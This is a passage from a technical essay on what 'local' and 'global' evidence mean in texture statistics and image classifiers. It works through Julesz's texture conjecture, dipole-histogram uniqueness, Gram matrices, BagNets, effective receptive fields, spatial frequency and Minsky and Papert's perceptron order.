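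His argument rests on demonstrations that readers can check by eye, not on measured error rates. In one, he took a 4-by-4 square of eight black and eight white dots, repeated it every eight dots across and down, and filled the gaps with random dots. The repeated squares cover a quarter of the area, so two dots eight apart match in ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ½ = 5/8 of cases, compared with half in a purely random area. This is a large second-order difference, yet the area looks as random as its surroundings. When the repeated square contains vertical bars, the area stands out, although the second-order difference is the same size. Misaligning the bars halves the difference, but the area stands out about as strongly.

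Julesz also stretched the rule for the even and odd textures, applying it to the corners of larger squares. People could still distinguish the textures when the corners were two dots apart, but not when they were three dots apart. Stretching the rule changed the range of the statistic, which is the greatest distance between the dots considered jointly. It did not change the order, because the rule still involved four dots at a time. Julesz thought people failed at three dots because the stretched rule no longer produced enough elongated blobs, not because vision has a fixed range of three dots.

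### Pair counts that determine a whole picture

Yellott reopened the matter in 1993 by proving that two finite images with the same third-order statistics must be identical, except that one may be shifted. So no sample of the even texture can have the same third-order statistics as a sample of the odd one. A third-order version of Julesz's conjecture is also trivially true, because two texture samples that share these statistics look alike simply by being the same image, apart from a shift.

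Seven years later, Chubb and Yellott (2000), in *Every discrete, finite image is uniquely determined by its dipole histogram*, proved that pairs are enough. Their histogram gives, for every distance and direction, the number of pairs with each combination of colours. A row of four pixels shows how the proof works, with 1 for black and 0 for white. Suppose that someone hides the row and reveals only these pairs, in no particular order:

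| Distance between the pixels | Pairs, read from left to right |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 10, 11 |
| 1 | 11, 10, 01 |

The first and last pixels are the only pair at distance 3, so both are 1. In the two pairs at distance 2, the left-hand pixels are the first and second. They add up to 2, so the second pixel is also 1. In the three pairs at distance 1, the left-hand pixels are the first, second and third. They also add up to 2, so the third pixel is 0, and the row is 1101. The same subtraction works for rows of any length with any number of colours, and for two-dimensional images if their rows are joined end to end.

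The theorem is less relevant to vision than it sounds. Its proof depends on the edges of the image, since long pairs fit only in certain places, and it uses the two members of each pair separately, never their relation. The proof also needs long distances. Chubb and Yellott show that distances up to about half the image's width and height are enough, or 112 pixels for an image 224 pixels wide, but they consider this much too long for biological vision. Their follow-up, *Dipole statistics of discrete finite images* (Chubb and Yellott, 2002), removes two other obstacles. Pair counts still determine the image when colours are registered only approximately, and an image of N pixels always has a set of at most N − 1 exact pair counts that determines it, provided N is known.

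Jonathan Victor, who co-wrote the 1978 paper, replied to Yellott in 1994 that the uniqueness theorem concerns individual images, whereas a texture is an ensemble of images, a view he and his colleagues still hold. Two ensembles can have the same average statistics even if no two of their samples do, just as two fair coins have the same chance of heads but rarely produce the same long sequence of tosses. Both results are correct, because the 1978 result is about the averages and the theorem is about the samples. The theorem also fails for some infinite images, as Yellott and Iverson pointed out in *Uniqueness properties of higher-order autocorrelation functions* (1992), and an ideal texture is infinite.

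Yellott had already objected to this reading. He argued that any two pictures can be treated as the only members of an ensemble, in which case they trivially share all their ensemble statistics. Victor's definition excludes most such collections because it requires ergodicity. Yellott's other objection is harder to dismiss. A viewer sees particular images, so any difference the viewer notices must be in those images, and 50 by 50 pixel samples of the even and odd textures have clearly different third-order statistics.

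But people do not seem to use these chance differences to tell textures apart. Yellott compared the odd texture with one made entirely by coin tosses. At a glance, people cannot tell apart samples of 10 by 10 pixels, whose third-order statistics differ greatly, but they can easily tell apart samples of 50 by 50 pixels, whose statistics are much more alike. A larger sample contains more evidence of the four-pixel rule, which would explain why people do better with it. Julesz's original conjecture fails even if one compares individual images. In 1981 the texture researcher Gagalowicz constructed easily distinguishable samples whose second-order statistics differed by only about 2 percent.

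An image classifier receives a single finite image, so the theorems apply to classifiers. A full set of pair counts leaves out the position of every pixel but still determines the cat's outline as well as its fur, so a statistic can leave out position without being local.

### Order and range

The rows 1101 and 1011 show what else is needed.

| Distance between the pixels | Pairs in 1101 | Pairs in 1011 |
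|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11, 10, 01 | 10, 01, 11 |
| 2 | 10, 11 | 11, 01 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 |

Both rows have the same counts of neighbouring pairs, with one 11, one 10 and one 01. Among pairs two steps apart, the first row has a 10 where the second has a 01. Both counts are second-order statistics, but only the longer-range count differs between the rows. Counts of only the pairs in which both pixels are black would agree at every distance, because the rows are mirror images. Upright and inverted A's agree for the same reason. So do the exact counterexamples to Julesz's conjecture that Yellott constructed in 1993, which is why they do not contradict the later theorem.

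A statistic thus has to have a short range to be local, whatever its order. The number of times a dark pixel lies exactly 100 pixels to the left of a bright one is a second-order statistic, but in a photograph of a cat it may relate one side of the animal to the other. The rule for the even texture is fourth-order, but it only relates pixels within a 2 by 2 block.

Even short-range statistics can determine a whole layout if the values are distinctive enough. Chubb and Yellott give the case of a row in which every pixel has a different value. If a row of four pixels contains the neighbouring pairs 9–2, 5–9 and 2–7, they can only fit together as 5, 9, 2, 7. Neighbour counts lose the layout when the same values recur in many places, as they do in fur, but counts of rare features may preserve much more of it.

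### Portilla and Simoncelli's model

Portilla and Simoncelli (2000), in *A Parametric Texture Model based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, limit the range explicitly. Their model passes a greyscale image through filters that respond to edges and lines at four orientations and four scales, and summarises the image and the filter responses in 710 numbers.

| Statistics | How many | What they capture |
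|---|---|---|
| Distribution of brightness in the image and in blurred copies of it | 17 | contrast and the balance of light and dark |
| Correlations between nearby points in the blurred copies | 125 | regular repetition and overall direction |
| Correlations between the strengths of filter responses at nearby positions, orientations and scales | 472 | edges, bars and corners |
| Alignment of responses at neighbouring scales | 96 | the difference between a line and an edge, and shading |

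For correlations across positions, "nearby" means at most three samples away in each direction. The model halves the width of the image at each coarser scale, so three samples cover more of the original image, reaching 24 pixels after three halvings.

To test the model, Portilla and Simoncelli start from random noise and adjust it until its 710 statistics match those of a given texture, which takes about 50 rounds. If the result looks different from the original, the statistics must omit something visible. If it looks the same, that supports the model without proving it, because another image with the same statistics might still look different. All four groups of statistics were necessary, since removing any one made synthesis fail for some textures. Without the correlations between response strengths, for example, spots of high contrast no longer lined up along edges.

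The model reproduces the even and odd textures, and its statistics for the two differ most in those same correlations. The correlations are second-order statistics of filter responses, but each response combines many pixels, so they can reflect a rule that doesn't show up in any pair of pixels. The order of a statistic therefore depends on whether one counts pixels or features.

*Equivalence of Julesz Ensembles and FRAME Models* (Wu, Zhu and Liu, 2000) generalizes the idea by defining a texture as a "Julesz ensemble", the set of all images that share the same values of some chosen statistics. Whether two images have the same texture then depends on which statistics are chosen. If the only statistic is the proportion of black, a picture of a cat has the same texture as its pixels in random order. If the statistics include all pair counts, every finite image has its own texture.

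Hand-built sets of texture statistics do not capture objects well. In the brain-imaging study *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces*, people performed at chance at identifying objects in images that matched the originals only in such statistics.

### The Gram matrix

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the hand-picked filters with the layers of VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. Their only statistic is the correlation between the activation maps of a layer. If Fᵢₖ is the response of filter i at position k, the entry for filters i and j is

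Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ · Fⱼₖ

The table of these entries for all pairs of filters in a layer is called the Gram matrix. Take two filters and four positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Filter 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Here G₁₁ = 2² + 1² = 5, G₂₂ = 1² + 3² = 10, and G₁₂ = 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Rearranging the four columns changes none of these values. But if only the responses of filter 2 move, to positions 2 and 4, G₁₂ falls to 0. The matrix records which features occur together but not where.

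The Gram matrix multiplies only feature responses at the same position, so its range on the feature map is the shortest possible. In pixels, its range is the width of the features' receptive field. The formula of Araujo and colleagues gives a width of 6 pixels after the first pooling layer of VGG-19, 52 after the third, 124 after the fourth and 268 after the fifth. Gram matrices of early layers are therefore local statistics, but by the fifth pooling layer the range exceeds the width of a 224-pixel image.

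To synthesise a texture, Gatys and colleagues start from noise and adjust its pixels to reduce the squared difference between its Gram matrices and those of the original. Matching only the first layer gives a result with little more structure than noise. Matching all layers up to the fourth pooling layer gives a result that, for many natural textures, is almost indistinguishable from the original, although the method has trouble with very regular structures such as brick walls. This requires matching about 852,000 numbers, more than five times as many as in a 224 by 224 colour image. Most are redundant, since matching about 10,000 gives textures of similar quality.

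A texture model does not need trained filters. *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) showed that a single layer of 1,024 random filters can produce convincing textures. Gatys and colleagues had concluded that training was necessary because synthesis failed when they gave VGG-19 random weights. The random filters in the single-layer model have not learned to detect an eye or a wheel, and each covers only an 11-by-11-pixel patch. If object parts appear in a "texture" made with VGG-19, they must therefore come from its deep, trained layers and not from the Gram matrix itself.

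### Object parts in a "texture"

Gatys and colleagues also applied their method to an ordinary photograph. The synthesised image preserved the arrangement within small regions but not the arrangement of the regions themselves. Including more layers made the intact regions larger. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a region 124 pixels wide could hold a cat's whole head, with the eyes and ears in place. Configural properties such as the closure of an eye's rim can survive in far smaller regions.

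They then trained a simple classifier to name the object in a photograph from a Gram matrix alone. With the matrix from the fifth pooling layer, the correct category was among the classifier's top five answers for 87.7 percent of images, compared with 88.6 percent for the full network. The receptive fields at this layer are wider than the image, so the features can already reflect the object's layout before the Gram matrix discards their positions. The result therefore doesn't show that local texture is enough to recognise objects.

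The matrix also retains some information about position. One of the original textures had a yellow box in the bottom left corner, and the synthesised versions had one near the same corner. Gatys and colleagues found that some filters respond only along the borders of the image, possibly because the network surrounds its input with zeros. A high value for such a filter paired with a "yellow" filter would mean that the yellow is near a border.

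Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, report that a similar network, VGG-16, was 90.1 percent accurate on ordinary photographs and 79.4 percent accurate on texture-synthesised versions of them, many of which people found very hard to recognise. Brendel and Bethge infer that VGG-16 relies on statistics of local features and not on global shape. The result is good evidence that the network tolerates a scrambled layout, but it does not show that the network ignores shape, because the scrambled images still contain whole object parts. The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair, because the synthesis preserves the kind of features that such networks detect, which are not necessarily the ones people use.

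Gram matrices do not match people's own texture categories closely either. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) used a program to group 5,640 images by the similarity of their Gram matrices. People had already sorted the images into 47 classes, such as "striped" and "bumpy". Knowing an image's class takes about 5.5 bits of information, and the groups supplied about 2.7 for the best of 12 networks. Networks that better predict brain activity and behaviour in object recognition did no better. A different grouping method might recover more, but two images with similar Gram matrices need not have what people would call the same texture.

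Geirhos and colleagues started the debate about texture bias with pictures such as a cat with elephant skin, which they made by style transfer, a technique that takes the texture from Gram matrices. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that the texture in such images still includes colour, contours and parts of silhouettes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that cuts patches only from an object's interior and reorders them to remove both local and global structure. A network that recognised an elephant by the contour of its eye could count as using texture in a style-transfer image, but the stricter procedure would remove that contour.

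## Global as large: receptive fields, patch size and spatial frequency

Size seems the easiest of the five senses of "global" to make exact, because we can count the pixels that a piece of evidence covers. Deciding which pixels to count is harder, because a unit can depend on a pixel too weakly to ever change the network's answer.

### The effective receptive field

A unit near the output of ResNet-50 has a receptive field wider than the image, so by that measure all its evidence is global. Luo and colleagues call this region the theoretical receptive field, and the part of it with a noticeable influence the effective receptive field. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017), a tutorial, instead uses "effective receptive field" for the whole theoretical region.

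To measure the effective field, Luo and colleagues pick a unit in the centre of the top layer and calculate how much its output would change if a single pixel changed slightly, which is the partial derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes such derivatives during training, gives them for all pixels at once. Luo and colleagues enter a 1 at the chosen unit and a 0 at every other unit of that layer, then run the calculation backwards to the image. In a non-linear network the derivatives depend on the image, so the researchers average them over many inputs.

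Central pixels have more influence because more routes lead from them to the unit. Take a one-dimensional network with three layers, whose filters are 3 pixels wide and have only 1s as weights. The receptive field is 7 pixels wide, and the number of routes from each pixel is

1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

With more layers, this profile approaches a bell curve. For n layers with equal weights and filters k pixels wide, its standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12). The effective field therefore grows only in proportion to √n, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to n. It takes 112 layers of 3-pixel filters to span a 224-pixel image. The standard deviation is then less than 9 pixels, so about 95 percent of the influence along each axis comes from a strip about 35 pixels wide.

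Real networks have unequal weights, but the effective field is still much smaller than the theoretical one. In a network that labels the parts of street scenes, Luo and colleagues found a theoretical field 505 pixels wide and an effective field about 100 pixels wide before training and 150 after. In a classifier for images of 32 by 32 pixels, the theoretical field was 74 pixels wide, but the effective field did not fill the image even after training.

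Researchers still use this method to compare network designs, for example in *Vision Non-Causal Trapezoidal Mamba* (2026). Their results suggest that the effective field depends heavily on training and on the task. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026), a similar measure of field size grew from layer to layer in trained vision transformers but hardly at all in untrained ones, although attention can connect any two patches from the start. *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (2026) reports that, in networks that trace blood vessels, the effective field almost stopped growing once larger filters no longer improved the tracing, even though the theoretical field left room for more.

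A bell curve has no edge, so the size of an effective field depends on a cut-off. Luo and colleagues include a pixel if its influence is more than about 4.6 percent of the central pixel's, and a higher threshold would give a smaller field. The derivatives also describe one pixel at a time, so they can show that a unit responds to both the cat's ear and its tail, but not whether their relative position matters.

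### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge took the opposite approach and built a network whose units can only use information from a small region of the image. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1 by 1 filters replace most of the 3 by 3 filters. A 1 by 1 filter combines the activation maps at a single position, so it does not widen the receptive field. The three versions have top-layer receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, each in effect a patch of the image.

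The network turns each patch into 2,048 features. From these it computes a score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, using the same weights for every patch. It then averages each category's scores over all patches and predicts the category with the highest average.

In 2019 it was surprising that patches 17 pixels wide were enough to put the correct category among the top five answers for 80.5 percent of ImageNet images, about the same as AlexNet. Patches 33 pixels wide, each covering about 2 percent of the image, raised this to 87.6 percent. A current version of ResNet-50 reaches 95.1 percent, so small patches are enough for most of the benchmark but not all of it.

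The highest-scoring patches show that the network recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. It recognised grooms by where the suit meets the neck, and flamingos by their beaks. Fingers and beaks are local shapes, so the success of BagNets shows that many ImageNet images can be classified from small patches, but leaves open how much the network relies on texture.

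Later classifiers of this kind have also come close to whole-image networks on some tasks. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), designed for chest X-rays, splits images of 512 by 512 pixels into 64 separate patches. On a set of everyday photographs, it labelled objects with 96.5 percent accuracy, against 97.7 percent for the same type of network applied to the whole image. Both scores are probably inflated, because most kinds of object are absent from most photographs and correctly labelling an object as absent counts towards accuracy.

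### Pooling over an image and integrating across it

A BagNet's answer depends on the whole image, even though each score comes from a small patch. Suppose that a photograph of a cat on a sofa consists of only three patches, with these scores:

| Patch | Cat | Dog | Sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Fur | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cushion | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Average** | **3** | **1** | **2** |

The answer is "cat". If we replace the ear with a blank patch that scores 0 for every class, the average for "cat" falls to 1 and the answer becomes "sofa". So the network uses the ear, and it uses the other two patches in the same way. But the averages are the same in all six possible orders of the three patches, so the answer would still be "cat" if the ear were below the cushion.

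The classifier in the example pools over the image, which means it evaluates each place separately and then adds up the results. A classifier integrates across an image if the evidence it draws from one place depends on what is in another, but here the ear always adds 2 points to the average for "cat", whatever the other patches contain. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle, since the frame and saddle don't affect what each wheel contributes.

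Brendel and Bethge used this property to test ordinary networks. They divided an image into a grid of squares and covered every second square in every second row with its average colour, first one at a time and then all together. If a network only pools, covering all these squares together lowers the score by the sum of the separate drops. In the table, covering the ear lowers the "cat" score by 2 points, covering the fur lowers it by 1, and covering both lowers it by 3. VGG-16 nearly followed this rule for parts more than 30 pixels apart, even though its theoretical receptive field is 212 pixels. Deeper networks deviated from it more, which is evidence that they integrate information over longer distances.

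The final step of a network does not determine whether its features are global or local. Many modern classifiers end with "global average pooling", which averages the features at all positions before computing the category scores. Karjauv (2026) notes in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* that if the scores are weighted sums of the features, this gives the same result as computing scores at each position and then averaging them. ResNet-50 therefore ends in the same way as a BagNet, but each position in ResNet-50's last feature map may already contain information from most of the image.

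Karjauv's experiments show this mixing. In two networks that use attention, at least one background position had the correct category as its top prediction in about 90 percent of images. When Karjauv covered the object, this fell to 35–38 percent, which means that much of the evidence in the background must have come from the object. In three convolutional networks, the rate fell from 34–56 percent to 24–35 percent. These results show that information moves between positions before the final pooling, but not that the network represents how the object's parts are arranged.

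A network can benefit from seeing more of an image even when it ignores how the parts are arranged. *Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images* (2026) describes a network that combines patches of bark without regard to their order. Its accuracy rose from 88.8 percent with 4 patches to 91.3 percent with 64, then barely changed up to 256. More patches give a better sample of the same bark, so a gain from a wider view does not prove that a network uses global structure.

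### Spatial frequency

Another measure is the size of a pattern's details. Any image is a sum of striped patterns that differ in spacing, direction and strength, and a calculation called the Fourier transform finds them. The spatial frequency of a striped pattern is the number of cycles, each a light stripe and a dark one, that fit into a given distance. In an image 224 pixels wide, a pattern of 4 cycles per image has stripes 28 pixels wide. At 112 cycles, the highest frequency the pixels can represent, each stripe is one pixel wide. Blurring an image removes the high frequencies, and subtracting the blurred copy from the original leaves only those frequencies.

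People understandably equate low frequencies with global structure, since a heavily blurred photograph of a cat on a sofa loses the hairs and whiskers but still shows a cat-sized blob in the right place. *Attention to local and global levels of hierarchical Navon figures* (Brand and Johnson, 2014) describes well-known experiments by Philippe Schyns and Aude Oliva with hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one scene, such as a city, with the high frequencies of another, such as a highway. People matched the coarse scene more accurately when a hybrid appeared for 30 milliseconds, and the fine scene more accurately when it appeared for 150 milliseconds.

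But frequency measures the width of the stripes, not the extent of the pattern. Every striped pattern in the sum, however fine, runs across the whole image. In a pen drawing of a cat, the outline is as large as the cat, but the line is only a few pixels wide, so the outline survives when the low frequencies are removed. In Brand and Johnson's first experiment, eight people recognised cities, highways, valleys and living rooms about as well from the high frequencies alone as from the low ones.

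### Compound letters without low frequencies

Psychologists have tested whether global means low spatial frequency by using Navon's figures, which are large letters made of small ones. People usually report the large letter faster. One technique, contrast balancing, draws each white line between two darker ones. If the brightness across a line differs from the grey background by −1, +2 and −1, the differences add up to zero, and blurring turns the line into plain grey. This removes the low frequencies of the large letter as well as those of the small ones.

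With ordinary compound letters, Brand and Johnson's participants took 380 milliseconds on average to report the large letter and 567 to report the small ones. With contrast-balanced letters, the times did not differ reliably. In *The role of spatial frequency in the processing of hierarchically organized stimuli*, Lamb and Yund (1993) likewise found that balancing slowed responses to the large letters but not to the small ones. Hubner (1997) cites two further studies in which the speed advantage for large letters disappeared after filters removed the low frequencies.

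So the advantage in speed seems to depend largely on low frequencies, but recognising the large letter does not. Brand and Johnson's participants still identified more than 90 percent of the balanced letters correctly at both levels. Low frequencies help people recognise the upper level quickly in ordinary figures, but they do not define it, because a large H made of contrast-balanced S's is still the upper level of its pattern.

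Other experiments tie the levels to frequency more loosely. Kimchi reports work by Gordon Shulman and colleagues, who tired people's eyes with striped patterns before the task. The stripes that most impaired reports of the large letter were coarser than those that most impaired reports of the small ones. In *Attending to global versus local stimulus features modulates neural processing*, Flevaris, Martínez and Hillyard (2014) summarise earlier findings that attending to the lower of the available frequencies helps global perception and attending to the higher ones helps local perception. On that account, no fixed frequency separates the levels. In *Lost in the Forest, Stuck in the Trees*, doing a task with only high-frequency or only low-frequency faces made no difference to how much the large letters later interfered with the small ones.

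### Which frequencies people and networks use

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies matter for recognising objects. Their method, critical-band masking, adds noise to an image in one narrow band of frequencies at a time. If a little noise in a band spoils recognition, the observer must depend on that band. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted low-contrast grey photographs into 16 categories, and for each of seven bands the researchers estimated how much noise reduced accuracy to 50 percent.

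People depended on a one-octave band of spatial frequencies, from roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. In a 224-pixel image, those are stripes only 2 to 4 pixels wide. Yet people rely on shape almost without exception. If global shape were the same as low frequency, this band should be much lower. The result makes more sense if people recognise shape largely by its contours.

The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide and extended to both lower and higher frequencies than the human band. Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias, the share of answers based on shape for images such as the cat with elephant skin. Width alone accounted for 29 percent of the differences in shape bias between networks. This is a correlation, and it concerns how selective a network is about spatial frequency more than whether it prefers coarse patterns.

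Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, that dividing frequencies into low and high is too crude. They compared networks by their resistance to adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors. More resistant networks depended more on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image and on the human band, but less on the band between them, from 7 to 14 cycles.

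The best recent evidence linking low frequencies with shape comes from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026). Blurring the test images, without retraining the network, raised the shape bias of a large vision transformer, OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, from 0.60 to 0.96, the same as the human average in the paper's comparison. The network's accuracy on a set of distorted images fell from 0.78 to 0.72, so it still recognised most of them.

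This shows that the texture in those test images is mostly finer than the shape, but not that the remaining shape information is global. The blur had a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, which halves the contrast of stripes about 7 pixels wide and weakens wider stripes less. An ear or a paw 40 pixels across would survive, so the network could still classify images by local shape. The same blur removes at least 85 percent of the contrast in the band that people depended on in the masking experiment. The two results are hard to combine, partly because Wolff and colleagues compared the network with people who saw each image for 200 milliseconds, while Subramanian and colleagues gave people unlimited time. Adding noise to a band also gives different results in people from filtering that band out.

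Low frequencies can also carry evidence unrelated to any object. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify textiles, tissue samples and types of ground, where the useful information is mostly fine-grained. The networks relied mainly on a few of the lowest frequencies, which the researchers attribute to shading and camera effects. Removing these frequencies from both the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10 percent, so here a feature as large as a gradual change in lighting was a shortcut.

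### Pixels, objects and resolution

All these measures need a cut-off between small and large, and no single number of pixels works for every image. If a cat fills a 224-pixel photograph, a patch 33 pixels wide may hold one eye. If the cat is at the far end of a garden and is 30 pixels tall, the same patch holds the whole animal. If the first photograph is saved at twice the resolution, the patch holds only part of the eye. The 64-pixel patches of *MedicalPatchNet* are wider in pixels than those of the largest BagNet but cover a smaller share of the image's width, an eighth compared with about a seventh. Resolution can also affect what a network learns, since Şirin and colleagues found that lower resolution made the low-frequency shortcuts stronger.

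A better unit is the size of the object. Face researchers often count cycles per face, and *Face Recognition in the Machine Reveals Properties of Human Face Recognition* reports that people recognize faces best at about 10 to 15 cycles. In a face 224 pixels wide, 10 cycles is a coarse pattern with stripes about 11 pixels wide, but in a face 20 pixels wide it is the finest pattern possible. However, this unit requires someone to decide what the object is and where it ends. Defining global by size then loses its main advantage over Navon's hierarchy, which was that it didn't require dividing the scene into units.

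If the object and the resolution are stated, size can define a limit on evidence. Brendel and Bethge suggest using BagNets to find how well a task can be solved with evidence of a given extent. The claim that patches 33 pixels wide are enough for 87.6 percent top-five accuracy on 224-pixel ImageNet images is clear and testable, but we can't tell from it what the network used within each patch. For the cat at the end of the garden, a single patch contains the closed outline and the position of the ears above the body, so evidence that is local in size can still include the shape of the whole animal.

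## Global as joint: how many parts must be combined

A small patch can hold a whole cat, so the size of a piece of evidence is a poor guide to how many pieces a classifier has to combine. An alternative is to call a property local if a few small pieces of the image are enough to judge it, and global if many pieces have to be considered together.

Minsky and Papert gave the first mathematical theory of this kind in *Perceptrons* (1969). They complained that people used "local" and "global" as if these were well-defined technical terms, when the meaning varied from one user to the next. But they thought the distinction had real content, and they tried to capture it for one simple type of machine.

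### The order of a property

That machine, the perceptron, is an early neural network that answers yes-or-no questions about a black and white image. Each of its detectors takes certain pixels as input and outputs 1 or 0. The perceptron multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold.

*Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) defined the order of a property as the smallest k for which some perceptron can decide it using detectors that each look at no more than k pixels. The order of a texture statistic is the same idea applied to a measurement instead of a decision. Deciding whether more than half the pixels are black has order 1, because counting single pixels is enough. Convexity has order at most 3. A figure is not convex if two of its pixels have a white pixel at their midpoint, so a perceptron can use one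 detector for every such triple and reject the figure if any of them responds.

Whether an image contains exactly one black pixel has order 2. Let the score be the number of black pixels minus twice the number of pairs of black pixels. Images with 0, 1, 2 and 3 black pixels score 0, 1, 0 and −3, and only images with exactly one black pixel score 1.

Minsky and Papert also studied diameter-limited perceptrons, whose detectors may each cover any number of pixels, provided that these lie close together. This restricts range instead of order. A diameter-limited perceptron cannot recognise images with exactly one black pixel. If a black pixel on the far left pushes the score past the threshold, and one on the far right does too, then both together push it further, because no detector covers both. So a property can require combining only two pixels at a time and still be impossible to recognise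 with detectors that each cover a million neighbouring pixels. Minsky and Papert started with the limit on diameter but came to find order more interesting. They concluded that the distinction they were after had less to do with geometry than with computation.

### Why connectedness has no fixed order

A figure is connected if a path of black pixels, each sharing an edge with the next, leads from any of its pixels to any other. Minsky and Papert used four figures to show that no diameter-limited perceptron can decide this. These four work the same way:

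```
A            B            C            D

#########    #########    #########    #########
#.......#    ........#    #........    .........
#########    #########    #########    #########
.........    #........    ........#    #.......#
#########    #########    #########    #########
```

B and C are connected. A and D are not, since each has a loose bar. Moving the link at the left end of A from the upper gap to the lower one produces B. Doing the same at the right end produces C, and making both changes produces D. Suppose a perceptron with a threshold of 0 gives A a score of −1 and B and C a score of 1. Each change then adds 2 to the score. If the bars are long enough, no detector covers both ends, so D must score −1 + 2 + 2 = 3, and the perceptron wrongly classifies it as connected. Other scores lead to the same contradiction.

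Detectors that each see only k pixels, taken from anywhere in the image, also cannot determine in general whether a figure is connected. Minsky and Papert proved this using figures in which every odd row is solid black and every even row may contain scattered black pixels. Such a figure is connected only if each even row has at least one black pixel to bridge the gap. For any fixed k, no weighted sum of k-pixel detectors can check this condition once there are enough rows of sufficient length. The order of connectedness therefore has no upper limit, and it grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of pixels.

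A harder case is parity, which is whether the number of black pixels is odd. Its order equals the total number of pixels in the image. Rearranging the pixels doesn't change parity, so one can average the weights over all rearrangements, and the score then depends only on the number of black pixels. With k-pixel detectors, the score is a polynomial of degree at most k in that number. The score must cross the threshold every time the number goes up by one, but such a polynomial can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least the total number of pixels.

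These theorems are about perceptrons with a single layer of weights, and it is easy to read too much into them. Wang (2000), in *On Connectedness*, points out that for an image of any fixed size, a perceptron could in theory have one detector for each connected figure, though it would need far too many of them. Minsky and Papert showed that a two-layer machine can compute parity with one unit per pixel, where each unit only checks whether the number of black pixels exceeds a certain value. They suspected that connectedness would remain impractical for such machines, but had no proof.

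### Local counts and the Euler number

One might conclude that anything true of a whole figure, and of none of its parts, takes large detectors. The Euler number is a counterexample. It is the number of connected components in a figure minus the number of holes, and a program can compute it without finding a single component or hole:

Euler number = black pixels − adjacent pairs + full 2 by 2 squares

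An adjacent pair is two black pixels that share an edge. The formula works because a pixel that extends a line adds one pixel and one pair, which cancel out. A pixel that closes a loop adds one pixel and two pairs, which lowers the total by 1 to count the new hole. If the loop is only a 2 by 2 block, it encloses no hole, so the last term adds the 1 back.

| Figure | Pixels | Adjacent pairs | Full squares | Euler number | Components | Holes |
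|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid 2 by 2 block | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 by 3 ring | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 by 3 ring and a separate pixel | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Image-processing software routinely uses such local counts. The MathWorks function for computing the Euler number examines 2 by 2 neighbourhoods. In one MathWorks example, touching circles form one object with four holes, so the Euler number is −3.

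The Euler number is as much a property of the whole figure as any other, yet it is a sum of counts over tiny regions. It does not determine whether a figure is connected, since the solid block and the ring with a separate pixel both have an Euler number of 1, but only the block is connected. The four figures in the proof above also have an Euler number of 1, because each has 29 pixels, 28 adjacent pairs and no full squares. In A and D this is two components minus one hole, and in B and C it is one component with no hole.

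Larger patches don't help. According to Vilfan's *The Complexity of Finite Functions* (1972), a list of how often every possible k by k pattern occurs in an image determines no topological properties (properties that survive stretching and bending) except those that follow from the Euler number. A BagNet scores each patch separately and averages the scores, so it uses no information beyond such a list. Training therefore cannot enable it to decide connectedness for all figures much larger than its patches.

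But if none of the figures has a hole, the Euler number equals the number of components, so 2 by 2 detectors are enough to decide connectedness. The same question can therefore be local for one collection of images and global for another.

### The globality degree

Order is a strict standard, because the perceptron has to be right about every possible image. In practice, researchers usually ask whether a network does better than chance on images from a particular source. Lotfi, Fini and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Sketch*, proposed a measure of globality for this purpose, adapted from work on language models by Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*

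The measure relies on mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Suppose an image consists of three squares, each made black or white by a separate fair coin toss. Someone guessing whether most of them are black starts with one bit of uncertainty. Seeing one black square raises the probability of "yes" from 1/2 to 3/4, and seeing a white one lowers it to 1/4. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is 0.81 bits, so one square provides 0.19 bits. If the question is instead whether the number of black squares is odd, even seeing two squares provides no information, because the third is equally likely to make the number odd or even.

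| Squares seen | Information about the majority | Information about parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 bits | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 bits | 0 |
| 3 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

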